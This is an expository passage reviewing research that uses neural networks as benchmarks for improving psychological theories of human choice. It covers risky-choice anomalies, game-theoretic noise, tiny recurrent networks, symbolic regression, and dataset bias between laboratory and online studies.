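Raw residuals are even less useful when almost every input is unique. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) studied nearly 83 million moves by 1.2 million users of a mobile app. The users played a version of tic-tac-toe in which the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Most positions after the opening appeared only once, so a surprising move might result from a flaw in the theory or from a player's carelessness.

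In their theory of planning, people score a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and then look ahead through possible moves and replies, discarding moves that seem poor. To imitate human mistakes, the theory adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a feature. It predicted 34.9% of the moves in held-out games. The researchers also trained 25 networks of increasing size until prediction stopped improving, and the largest got 41.7% right.

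For each position, the researchers compared the probabilities that the network and the theory gave to every possible move. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move further apart. They then inspected the positions with the largest divergence and grouped them by hand.

In the first group, people preferred to open in a corner, especially the upper left, although this brings no strategic advantage. The researchers added a preference for corners, which improved prediction slightly. In the second group, the theory failed to block an opponent who was about to win. It scored attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it discarded the defensive move before looking ahead, so its search did not detect the coming loss. Neither people nor the network systematically made this mistake. Adding a weight for immediate threats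 corrected it, and the two changes together closed about a tenth of the gap between the theory and the network in average log-likelihood per move.

In the third group of positions, people seemed to build, or defend against, rows of three at the edge of the board that had no empty square left for a fourth piece. The researchers added these "phantom features" to the theory. The positions in this group then dropped off the list of large gaps, but prediction over all held-out games became very slightly worse. The features apparently worsened predictions in other positions as much as they improved them in these. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that people use phantom features, though a different version of the idea might work. Correcting the errors that suggested a feature is therefore not enough to justify keeping it.

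These tests used held-out games from the same app, so they guard against overfitting but can't show that the effects occur elsewhere. Kuperwajs and colleagues recognise that their manual grouping may reflect their own expectations. They suggest that an algorithm could group the positions first, or that expert players could interpret them.

### Choices that no version of the theory can fit

A large smoothed residual may disappear when researchers change the theory's parameters. A flexible theory can often fit any single choice, as expected-utility theory did with the choice between the sure 40 and the even chance of 100. To show that the theory itself is wrong, researchers need a set of choices that no single utility function can fit.

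The best-known example is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first choice, people can have $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second. Writing u(5) for the utility of $5 million and so on, the first choice implies

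u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

The second implies

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

Either choice is possible on its own, but together they contradict each other whatever the utilities are.

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, search for such examples automatically. They define an anomaly as a minimal set of inputs and outcomes that a theory cannot fit, which means that the theory can fit whatever remains if any member is removed. Let G be the set of all prediction functions that the theory allows, such as one for every possible utility function. For sets of n inputs, the search looks for

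max over x₁, …, xₙ of min over g in G of (1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), f̂(xᵢ))

where ℓ is a measure of error that is zero only when the two predictions are equal. The inner step finds the version of the theory that best fits the network's predictions, and the outer step looks for inputs on which even that version fits badly. The search starts with single inputs and moves on to larger sets. A second procedure starts from one input and gradually changes it in ways that leave every allowed function's prediction the same while the network's prediction changes. Both procedures share the blind spot of scientific regret minimization, because a network that has learned one of the allowed functions produces no anomalies at all.

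Mullainathan and Rambachan first tried the procedures on simulated choices that followed prospect theory, and recovered known anomalies for expected utility. They then trained a small network on problems from choices13k, holding out 1,000 of the 9,831 for testing. For lotteries with two possible prizes each, they obtained 881 anomalies. In 753 of these, the network predicted that most people would choose a clearly inferior lottery. These predictions reflect a known feature of the dataset, in which such choices occur on 14% of problems.

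The remaining 128 anomalies were pairs of problems in which the predicted choice reversed from one problem to the other. Some generalise the common ratio effect, a known reversal that occurs when the chances of winning shrink by the same factor in both lotteries. Others are new, as far as Mullainathan and Rambachan know. In one new type, the lottery that people rejected in the first problem is worse in the second, and the lottery they chose is better, yet the predicted choice switches to the one that became worse.

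Lotteries with three possible prizes produced another 1,982 anomalies, again mostly choices of a clearly inferior lottery. One of the others shows how a reversal can contradict the theory:

| Problem | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery | Predicted majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.63 for certain | 15% $4.30, 61% $6.17, 24% $8.51 | Safer |
| B | 30% $4.63, 67% $5.04, 3% $5.81 | 36% $4.30, 36% $6.17, 28% $8.51 | Riskier |

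Expected utility can explain the choice in problem A only if receiving $4.30 instead of $4.63 is so bad that a 15% chance of it outweighs an 85% chance of a much larger prize. But someone with those preferences should also refuse the riskier lottery in problem B, where the chance of $4.30 is 36%.

Researchers need new data to check the anomalies because the search looks for extreme disagreements between the network and the theory, and so may find inputs where the network is badly wrong. They also need new data because the network predicts shares of a population, while expected utility is a theory of individuals. If 55% of people choose the safer lottery in problem A and 55% choose the riskier one in problem B, as few as 10% may show the anomaly by making both choices. Researchers have to give both problems to the same people to find out who does.

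Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 anomalies on 1,047 paid participants. On average, 11.4% of participants violated expected utility on the pairs that generalise the common ratio effect, 8.5% on the new type described above and 7.2% on the three-prize lotteries. They report that these rates are similar to those for the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect. The rate was significantly above zero for 26 of the 30 pairs of two-prize problems, after a correction for multiple testing.

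A rate above zero is evidence against expected utility without mistakes. It is weaker evidence against a version in which people follow the theory but sometimes slip. Someone who prefers the safer lottery in both problems, but picks the wrong one a tenth of the time, would choose the safer lottery in the first problem and the riskier one in the second 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Researchers could estimate how often people slip by giving them the same problem twice.

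### Letting a language model propose the revision

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Centaur provides the reference predictions. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the theory, so people don't have to look for patterns in the residuals themselves.

The test case was an existing experiment in which people judged which of two imaginary products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was, from 90% down to 60%. The researchers started from three simple theories of how people choose. In the first, people count the approvals. In the second, they weight each approval by the expert's reliability. In the third, called take-the-best, they follow the most reliable expert who approved only one of the two products.

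In each round, a program fits the theory to each participant's choices, then compares the probabilities that the theory and Centaur gave to each actual choice. It selects a choice if Centaur's log probability is at least 0.05 higher than the theory's. This threshold is low. If the theory gave a choice a probability of 50%, the program selects it if Centaur gave it about 53% or more. Qwen3-32B receives the selected choices and the theory's code, and returns new code.

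The researchers ran this ten times from each starting theory, with five rounds per run. They scored the results with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters; lower scores are better. The final theories averaged 80.72, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, and the best scored 71.73. One of the best theories gives extra weight to the most reliable expert, by an amount that varies between participants, so it can behave like take-the-best for one person and like a weighted sum for another. The same idea appeared in several runs.

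These results are weaker evidence than the Moral Machine experiments. The AIC does not penalise the number of formulas the language model tried, so the best of thirty runs may have scored well partly by luck, and the researchers tested none of the new theories in a fresh experiment. They also instructed Qwen3-32B to return only code, without explanation, so readers must work out for themselves what the selected choices had in common and why the change to the theory should describe how people decide.

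## How can the gap be turned into a theory that people can read?

In scientific regret minimization, a person or a language model has to do the hardest step, which is working out what the residuals have in common. Another approach is to build a network into the theory from the start. Researchers keep the theory's form, let a network learn one of its parts from people's choices, and see how much of the gap closes. If most of it closes, the theory's form may have been right and only that part wrong. If little of it closes, and training has come close to finding the best version of that part, then changing that part alone isn't enough.

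### A network inside a theory

If V(A) is the expected utility of gamble A, people choose A with a probability proportional to exp{ηV(A)}. The more reliably they choose the gamble they value more, the larger η is. Economists usually pick a formula for the utility function u, such as a square root, and fit one or two numbers in it. A network that takes a payoff and returns a utility can replace that formula, and the theory combines the utilities with the probabilities as before.

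Suppose this model predicts that 60% of people will prefer an even chance of 100 to a sure 40, when only 30% do. Training then changes the network's weights so that u(100) falls or u(40) rises. But the network has to return the same utility for 40 in every problem, so it can't correct this prediction without affecting others. After thousands of problems, it has learned roughly the utility function that best fits all of them. The network may have hundreds of weights, but researchers can plot it as a single curve because it turns one number into another.

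Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tried this on risky choice in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. In each problem, participants chose between two gambles, and they were paid according to one randomly selected choice. The researchers trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

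The models form a ladder in which each one contains the one above it as a special case. Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the model favours the gamble that most participants chose.

| Model of gamble A | What the network learns | What the step tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: Σ xᵢpᵢ | Nothing | Starting point | – |
| Expected utility: Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ | u | Do people value payoffs subjectively? | 81.41% |
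| Prospect theory: Σ u(xᵢ)π(pᵢ) | u and π | Do they also weight probabilities subjectively? | 82.33% |
| Value-based: f(x_A, p_A) | The whole value of a gamble | Is the value more than a sum of separate terms, one for each outcome? | – |
| Unconstrained: g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B) | The whole prediction | Does the other gamble affect how people value this one? | 84.81% |

The learned utility function resembled those economists had proposed. It valued extra money less and less and treated losses differently from gains. It needed only about a quarter of the data to predict better than any published formula. The learned probability weights were too high for low and medium probabilities, as in prospect theory, but by much less than researchers usually find.

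Peterson and colleagues also let networks learn the parts of cumulative prospect theory. This version predicted better than the original prospect theory on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. It may have done worse on large datasets because it can't predict that people will choose a clearly inferior gamble, which participants in choices13k sometimes did.

The last two steps in the sequence of models reduced squared error the most. The value-based model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility, and the unconstrained network added the largest improvement of all. A better utility function or better probability weights therefore can't close the whole gap, because the sum that combines them is also wrong.

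The unconstrained network is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the model with learned utilities, a difference of about 330 of the 9,831 problems. No model could reach 100% accuracy, since the majority in a small sample sometimes differs from the majority in the population. Comparing the models also can't show whether the other gamble matters to people in general or only in problems like the ones in this dataset.

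### Mixing two utility functions

The unconstrained network at the top of the ladder is again a black box. To find out which information it needed, Peterson and colleagues went back to prospect theory and let its two functions depend on other features of the problem:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁)π(pᵢ, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ stand for the extra information the researchers supply. Predictions barely improved when c₁ contained only the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it contained the payoffs of both gambles. Adding the probabilities of both gambles to c₂ helped only a little more. So most of the improvement came from letting people's utility for a payoff depend on what else they could win or lose in either gamble.

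The researchers then compared the classic theories with their best network and found that the predictions differed most on problems with a clearly inferior gamble and on problems that set a likely loss against a very uncertain gamble. This led them to a model they call a mixture of theories. It contains two utility functions and two sets of probability weights, and two small networks determine how much each counts in a given problem. If one gamble is clearly inferior, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it.

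In a made-up example of this mixing, a gamble offers an even chance of winning 100 or losing 80. If losses count the same as gains, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. If losses count double, it is worth 50 − 80 = −30. A mixture that gives the second function a weight of ω values the gamble at 10 − 40ω, which is negative once ω exceeds a quarter. The network sets ω after receiving both gambles in a problem, so the predicted sensitivity to losses can vary between problems.

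After training, one of the two utility functions treated gains and losses alike, and the other gave losses more weight. One set of probability weights matched the stated probabilities, while the other gave too much weight to low ones. The model was 84.15% accurate, slightly less than the unconstrained network, but its squared error was slightly lower. It also needed less data. When the researchers adjusted it to individual participants, its squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

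Anyone familiar with prospect theory can read the four curves, but the weights still come from networks. Peterson and colleagues found the features that best predicted the weights. For the utility functions, these were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied. A reader would still need a rule that turns these features into a weight.

### Games in which the noise varies

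*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to two-player games. Each player picks one of two actions without knowing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine both payoffs. The researchers generated 1,208 such games and counted each one once from each player's side, for a total of 2,416. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 participants, who each played 20 games with no feedback between games.

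In this game from the study, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's:

| | Other picks C | Other picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **You pick B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own action. The other player here never does worse with C than with D, and if they pick C, you get 34 from B and only 17 from A. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts that you will always pick B.

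Theories of limited reasoning make less extreme predictions. A level-1 player assumes that the other picks at random, so A is worth 23.5 on average and B is worth 24.5. A level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1. To a level-1 opponent, C is worth 11 on average and D 4.5, so you should expect C and pick B. These theories also allow for mistakes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp{−η[EU(A) − EU(B)]})

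where EU is the expected utility of an action and a small η means that choices are noisy. Suppose a level-2 player cares only about expected points and thinks the other player is equally noisy. With η = 0.1, this player expects C with a probability of 66% and picks B 65% of the time. With η = 0.3, the figures are 88% and 98%.

A standard theory uses the same η for every game. Zhu and colleagues let a network set η for each game from the payoffs, and did the same for the player's belief about the other player's noise and for the level of reasoning. They scored each model's completeness on a scale from random guessing (0%) to an unconstrained network (100%).

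| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with fixed noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with fixed noise, fixed beliefs about the other's noise, and risk aversion | 86% |
| Level 2, with noise and beliefs about noise set for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, noise and beliefs, all set for each game | 97% |

The paper's text compares the 97% with the 82%, but the 86% is a fairer baseline because that model, like the 97% one, lets people misjudge how noisy the other player is. Letting the parameters vary between games therefore closes about four fifths of the gap left by the 86% model.

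Zhu and colleagues conclude that variation between games in a player's own noise matters more than variation in the player's beliefs about the other's noise. In their 2024 preprint, the model with level-2 reasoning reached 94% when only the player's own noise varied and 74% when only the belief did. But the same theory reached 86% with both fixed. The model with varying beliefs could have matched that by learning a constant, so its lower score suggests a training problem or overfitting and is poor evidence that beliefs hardly vary.

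### What makes a game complex?

The network that sets η is hard to read, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a simpler description of what it had learned. They fit a regression to predict each game's η from features of the payoffs, using a method that gives the less useful features a weight of zero. They call the resulting score a complexity index.

In the preprint's version, seven of the 18 features kept a weight. For example, a game counts as simpler if some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, and as more complex if finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning. It also counts as more complex if each of your two actions is much better than the other against one of the other player's actions, but the two are about equal on average. In the game above, B is better by 17 points against C and A is better by 15 against D, so their averages differ by only one point.

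The index accounts for 33% of the variation in the learned noise, and the other two thirds has no readable description yet. The 97% completeness figure therefore applies to the theory with networks inside it.

As a check, the researchers compared the index with response times, which they hadn't used in training. People took longer over games that the index rated as more complex, with a correlation of 0.21. In a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, the correlation was 0.23, and the index also correlated with how unsure people said they were about their choice, at 0.24. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. A correlation of 0.23 means that the index accounts for about 5% of the variation in response times between games.

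### Networks small enough to plot

In these models the network serves as one part of an existing theory. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) instead makes the whole network small enough to read. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a few numbers, one for each unit, from each step to the next. A network with a single unit must store everything it retains about the past in one number.

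In one of their tasks, monkeys chose repeatedly between two actions. One action brought a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these rates switched without warning. Ji-An and colleagues trained a separate network for each animal. After each choice, the network received the action and its result, updated its numbers and predicted the next choice. Two units were enough for the best predictions in this task, and four in a harder task with mice. The researchers also compared the networks with more than 30 existing models. In the animal tasks, the networks predicted choices better than every existing model that tracks the same number of quantities. The networks are more flexible, with 40 to 80 weights for one or two units compared with 2 to 10 parameters in the existing models, but the researchers scored all of them on held-out choices.

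With one unit, a single graph can show the whole strategy. The horizontal axis is the animal's current preference, measured as the logarithm of P(A₁)/P(A₂), and the vertical axis is how much that preference changes after the next trial. Each combination of action and reward has its own curve. Where a curve crosses zero, the preference would stay the same.

Different theories produce different graphs. In simple reinforcement learning, which adjusts the value of an action after each reward, an unrewarded choice moves the animal towards indifference. In a Bayesian theory, where the animal infers which action is currently better, an unrewarded choice of one action has the same effect as a reward for the other. The graph for one monkey looked more like the one for reinforcement learning, but some of its lines were curved where the theory's are straight, which means the monkey's learning rate depended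 on its current preference.

In a network with two units, the value of the chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action after an unrewarded choice. None of the existing models contained this rule, and the usual assumption is that the value drifts towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, which then outperformed versions with the usual rule and predicted nearly as well as the network. The final model contains no network, so this method goes all the way from the gap to a theory that people can read.

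The researchers also trained networks on simulated choices from known strategies. The best network had the same number of units as the number of quantities the true strategy tracked, and it predicted as well as the true model. So the method can recover an existing theory when that theory is right.

However, it needs a lot of data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one individual to beat the existing models, and experiments with people typically collect 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues got around this by training one large network on everyone, then a tiny network for each individual to imitate it. For one mouse, that reduced the requirement from 3,000 choices to 350. But networks with 5 to 20 units predicted human choices best, and that is too many units to plot on a single graph. The researchers therefore summarised smaller networks with linear equations, which are easier to read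 but only approximate the network.

### Turning a learned curve into a formula

Symbolic regression is a method of searching for a formula that other researchers can analyse or apply elsewhere, which a plotted curve doesn't give them. A program builds many candidate formulas from variables, numbers and operations such as addition and exponentiation, and favours short ones that closely match the network's outputs.

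D'Ambrogio's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Efficiently in Uncertain and Structured Worlds* (2026), applied this approach to how people decide whether to keep gathering information or make a choice. Some parts of the model came from existing theory, and a network learned how much people value further information. Symbolic regression then replaced the network with exponential functions that combine evidence about the option a person is attending to with evidence about the other one. Adjustable parameters in these formulas capture differences between people. D'Ambrogio reports that the formulas also predict behaviour in independent experiments where people must balance trying out options against using the best one.

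Success on other tasks matters because many formulas can match the same curve. Suppose a network has learned the utility function 0.57√x from payoffs between 25 and 100. The formula 2.59 ln(1 + x/12.5) stays within 4% of it over that range. But for a payoff of 1,000, the square root gives about 18 and the logarithm about 11. Searching for the shortest accurate formula doesn't show which of them describes people, so researchers need to test both on problems with larger payoffs.

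The language model described earlier, which rewrote theories of product choice, also searched over readable formulas, but it worked directly on the theory's code. This allows larger changes, such as a different rule for each type of person, but leaves no single learned curve to check the new formula against.

### Different theories can close the same gap

As the games study shows, a theory with a network inside it can predict almost as well as an unconstrained network even if neither people nor the network work the way the theory describes. According to the preprint, the model used networks to set the noise and the beliefs about noise for each game, and it reached 96% completeness when it assumed that players reason at level 2 and 94% at level 3. A third version, which assumed an equilibrium in which both players allow for noise, reached 95%. These theories make different assumptions about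 how people reason, but the small differences in their scores are a weak basis for choosing between them. It would be better to compare them on games in which they predict different choices.

Similar scores also don't mean that a theory and a network make the same predictions. The mixture of theories and the unconstrained network are each wrong on 15% to 16% of problems. If they were wrong on entirely different problems, they would disagree on 31% of all problems. The real figure is probably much lower, since noise in the data will often make both wrong on the same problem, but we can't calculate it from accuracy alone.

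Peterson and colleagues found some further evidence when they plotted the problems by the activity of the units inside the unconstrained network. Problems where the mixture relied on a given function formed distinct clusters. So the network separates these problems internally, but it could do that without computing two utility functions, or even one.

### A learned part can absorb what the theory leaves out

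Training adjusts the network to reduce error, whatever its source. If the theory omits something that affects people's choices, the learned part may compensate for the omission, and researchers may then misread what it has learned.

A square-root utility function and a low weight for the even chance both predicted that 32% would gamble when choosing between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100. Suppose the low weight is the true explanation, but researchers let a network learn the utility function and leave the probabilities as they are. The network can then fit this choice with the square root, and the researchers could wrongly conclude from the curve that extra money matters less to these people. Training on diagnostic inputs as well would make this mistake less likely.

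Something similar may have happened with the complexity index. In the preprint, the feature with the largest weight is how far your highest possible payoff exceeds the other player's. Zhu and colleagues treat this difference as a source of difficulty, but their theory assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. If some people give up points to avoid an unfair result, those choices can only appear as noise under the theory, and unequal games will score as complex on the index. The link with response times doesn't rule this out, since weighing fairness against money could also take time.

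A learned part can also blend different people into a rule that none of them follows. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive and Interpretable*, studied 965 people who each made 150 choices between four options with changing payoffs. Their starting theory updates the value v of the chosen option after a reward r:

new v = v + α(r − v)

With their fitted α of 0.77, a value of 0.50 and a reward of 0.80 give a new value of 0.73. The researchers then trained a network to learn this rule from the data. The learned rule was similar to the original for options that people already valued highly, but it kept low values low whatever the reward.

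This could mean that people ignore good news about options they have judged to be poor. But Eckstein and colleagues point out that some participants may instead have paid little attention, so they earned small rewards and hardly responded to them, while others earned more and learned as the theory predicts. A single rule fitted to everyone would then reflect inattentive people at low values and attentive people at high ones. Training a separate network for each person would avoid this, but 150 choices are too few to train one.

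Changing the update rule had only a small effect on prediction. Eckstein and colleagues improved prediction much more by adding a second component that tracks a person's past choices and ignores rewards. Replacing only the update rule would have produced a more flexible theory of learning from rewards, but it would have missed a large part of what people were doing.

### Is there always a practical way to find the readable theory?

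A simple and accurate theory may be very hard to find, even if it exists. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths argue this in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024), using a distinction from the theory of machine learning. Proper learning must produce a result of a specified form, such as expected utility, while improper learning can produce any function that predicts well and is quick to compute. For some problems, improper learning is easy but proper learning is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

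Their example is a rule that counts features. Suppose people consider a car if it has enough of the features that matter to them:

a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ ≥ b

Each z is 1 if the car has that feature and 0 if not. Each weight a is 1 if the feature matters and 0 if not, which makes the weights easy to read. With the features electric, white and cheap, the weights 1, 0, 1 and a threshold of 2 describe someone who wants a car that is both electric and cheap.

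If the weights can be any numbers, linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a set that fits the data. It might return 0.9, 0.1 and 1.2 with a threshold of 1.5. These make the same predictions for all eight possible cars, but a reader would wrongly conclude from them that colour matters a little and price matters more than the engine. Recovering weights of 0 and 1 is the NP-hard problem. With three features, a computer can try all eight combinations of weights, but with 40 there are about a trillion, and no known shortcut works in every case.

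Reichman and colleagues add that it is NP-hard to decide whether a model below a given size can fit a dataset, so researchers may be unable to tell whether a compact theory exists. They also note that it can be very hard to verify simple properties of a network, such as whether its output always rises when a payoff does.

These results are about the worst case, and a particular dataset may be much easier. Reichman and colleagues say the results are no reason to stop looking for explanations in this way. Some well-known theories are easy to learn in their proper form, including exponential discounting, where a payoff loses the same fraction of its value with each period of delay. The results also apply to finding an exact fit within a given class of rules, but a psychologist may accept a slightly less accurate rule or one from a different class.

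A short theory may also be unable to predict people's choices as well as a network does. Reichman and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy to be unavoidable, because so many things influence a decision. They argue that psychologists have favoured simple theories partly because complex ones would have overfitted their small datasets. If that is right, the most accurate theories will become longer and harder to read as datasets grow.

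## When does the gap come from the data and not from the world?

Larger datasets can support more detailed theories, but more data only corrects errors that average out. A network learns whatever is predictable in its data, including the habits of the people who took part and the effects of how researchers collected the answers. Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't reduce these patterns.

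Guessing is a simple case. Suppose a share q of the participants in an online study pick between two gambles without reading them, while the rest choose as the wider population would. The expected share choosing a gamble is then

(1 − q)f(x) + q/2

and with enough data the network learns this quantity instead of f(x). If a theory is exactly right, so that g(x) = f(x), the gap between network and theory is

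(1 − q)f(x) + q/2 − f(x) = q(0.5 − f(x))

If 20% of participants guess, the gap is zero when the population is evenly split and −9 percentage points when 95% would choose the gamble. The gap is therefore largest on the easiest problems, even though the theory is right about them. A ranking by smoothed residuals would put these problems at the top, because the network smooths away sampling noise but not a bias that affects the whole dataset.

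### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias in choices13k, the online dataset behind the mixture of theories. Held-out testing can't detect it, since the held-out answers come from the same kind of participants under the same conditions. So they used transfer testing, training a model on one dataset and scoring it on another.

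Their main comparison was with CPC15, a dataset from a 2015 competition to predict people's choices. It covers 150 problems and 446 students from two Israeli universities, who made their choices in a laboratory. Each student worked through 30 problems, choosing 25 times in each, and earned about 45 shekels on average. The choices13k participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk. They worked through 20 problems, choosing ten times in each, and received $0.75 and a bonus.

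A network trained on 150 problems alone would overfit. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained it first on artificial choices generated by BEAST, a psychological model of risky choice, and then on the laboratory data. They trained a second network on choices13k only. They also trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts problems by a series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out problems, multiplied by 100.

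| Model | Source of training data | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Laboratory (after BEAST) | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Random forest | Online | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | Laboratory, with noise fitted online | 1.43 | 1.53 |

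It is safest to compare the two networks on the same dataset, because the datasets contain different amounts of sampling noise. On laboratory choices, the laboratory-trained network was typically off by 7 percentage points and the online-trained one by 14. On online choices, the laboratory-trained network was off by 17 points and the online-trained one by 11. The online dataset, Choices13k, has more than 80 times as many problems as the laboratory dataset, CPC15, so if size were all that mattered, the online-trained network should have done well on both.

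Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias, a systematic difference between datasets that researchers would expect to show the same behaviour. The random forests show it too, so it isn't specific to neural networks. It also appears in a third dataset, collected later at the same two universities, where the laboratory-trained network had an error of 0.64 and the online-trained network had an error of 2.38.

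### Where the two networks disagree

The two datasets have few problems in common, so the researchers couldn't compare people's answers directly. Instead, they compared the two networks' predictions on the choices13k problems and looked for problem features that predicted the difference. In a linear regression, the basic description of the gambles accounted for 12% of the variation. Adding simple derived quantities, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%.

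The best single predictors all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. When one gamble was much better, the online-trained network predicted a share closer to 50:50 than the laboratory-trained network did. The researchers found this pattern by using concepts from earlier theories. They also tried SHAP, an automatic method that assigns each input part of the responsibility for a prediction, but they couldn't readily identify these features from its results.

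The difference was especially clear when one gamble dominated the other. A gamble dominates another if, for every amount of money, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and a better chance for some amount. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 90% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 | 85% $96, 5% $90, 10% $12 |
| Chance of at least $14 | 95% | 90% |
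| Chance of at least $90 | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least $96 | 90% | 85% |

Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less will choose A, whatever their attitude to risk. Differences in taste can't explain a choice of B within that theory, so such problems help detect mistakes.

In the laboratory data, people chose the dominating gamble 84% to 100% of the time in 95% of these problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Having fewer people per problem widens the range, but sampling noise alone wouldn't also shift it down.

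### Adding noise to the laboratory network

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had more decision noise, meaning more randomness in how they chose. They tested this by adding noise to the predictions of the network trained on laboratory data and checking whether the result resembled the online data.

Their noise model has two parameters. The first, k, shrinks the log odds of the network's prediction p, which moves the prediction towards 50%:

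p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp{−k · log[p/(1 − p)]})

The second, q, is the share of participants who guess. The final prediction is (1 − q)p₁ + q/2. The researchers estimated k as 0.62 and q as 0.28 on the choices13k training problems.

If the laboratory-trained network predicts that 95% will choose a gamble, the first step lowers this to 86% and the second to 76%. A prediction of 70% becomes 63% and then 59%, while a prediction of 50% does not change.

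On held-out online problems, the added noise reduced the laboratory-trained network's error from 2.77 to 1.53. Thomas and colleagues say this closes more than half of the difference between the networks. It closes 84% of the difference from the online-trained network in the table, which had an error of 1.30, and 70% of the difference from their best network for these problems, which was trained on BEAST's artificial choices before choices13k and had an error of 1.00.

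This is a large effect for only two numbers, and it suggests that the datasets differ mainly in how far choices lean towards 50:50. But the researchers fitted the numbers to online choices, so the result doesn't mean that the laboratory network can predict online behaviour without being adjusted to online data.

It also doesn't show that 28% of the online participants were guessing. They made ten choices per problem, compared with the students' 25, so they had less chance to learn from feedback. The two groups may also have had different reasons to concentrate. Either difference could bring the shares closer to 50:50, as guessing would.

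### Two readings of the same gap

Problems with a dominated gamble make up 16% of choices13k. They were among the cases that led Peterson and colleagues to their mixture of theories, in which a fixed share of people choose the dominated gamble. Peterson and colleagues treated the gap as something a theory of choice should include, but Thomas and colleagues attribute much of it to noise in one online study, which a general theory shouldn't include.

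The two readings differ less than they appear to. The fixed share describes how often people choose the dominated gamble but not why, so it may itself be a measure of noise. The dispute is over whether the same share would hold for other people and in other settings.

Peterson and colleagues also tested their models on participants from Prolific, another online service. This makes it less likely that the gap is peculiar to Mechanical Turk, but it could still come from online studies in general. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory may not be the better standard, because laboratory participants often ignore instructions too and did worse than online workers on one attention check.

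The criticism is also limited because Thomas and colleagues trained unconstrained networks and leave open whether more constrained models, such as the mixture, would transfer better. They have therefore not shown that noise explains the mixture's other main feature, that the utility of a payoff depends on both gambles in the problem.

Researchers could separate the two readings by giving students and online workers the same dominated problems, with the same pay and feedback, and presenting each problem again later with the gambles' positions swapped. Suppose 20% choose the dominated gamble the first time. If that is because 40% of participants guess, 10% will choose it both times, but if it is because 20% follow a rule that favours it, such as counting the number of large prizes, nearly 20% will. Participants in both studies chose repeatedly within each problem, but the data that Thomas and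 colleagues analysed contain only overall shares.

Looking for dominated gambles that most people choose would also help. Guessing can lower the share choosing the better gamble to 50% but no lower, so a reliable majority for the worse gamble would have to come from something else.

### Averages that describe nobody

Even without any noise, a dataset of averages can contain a pattern that no participant shows. Suppose three people choose between options A, B and C, two at a time, and each has a consistent order of preference:

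| Choice | Person 1 (A over B over C) | Person 2 (B over C over A) | Person 3 (C over A over B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 67% |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 67% |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 67% |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. A network trained on the majority shares will correctly learn to predict 67% for each pair.

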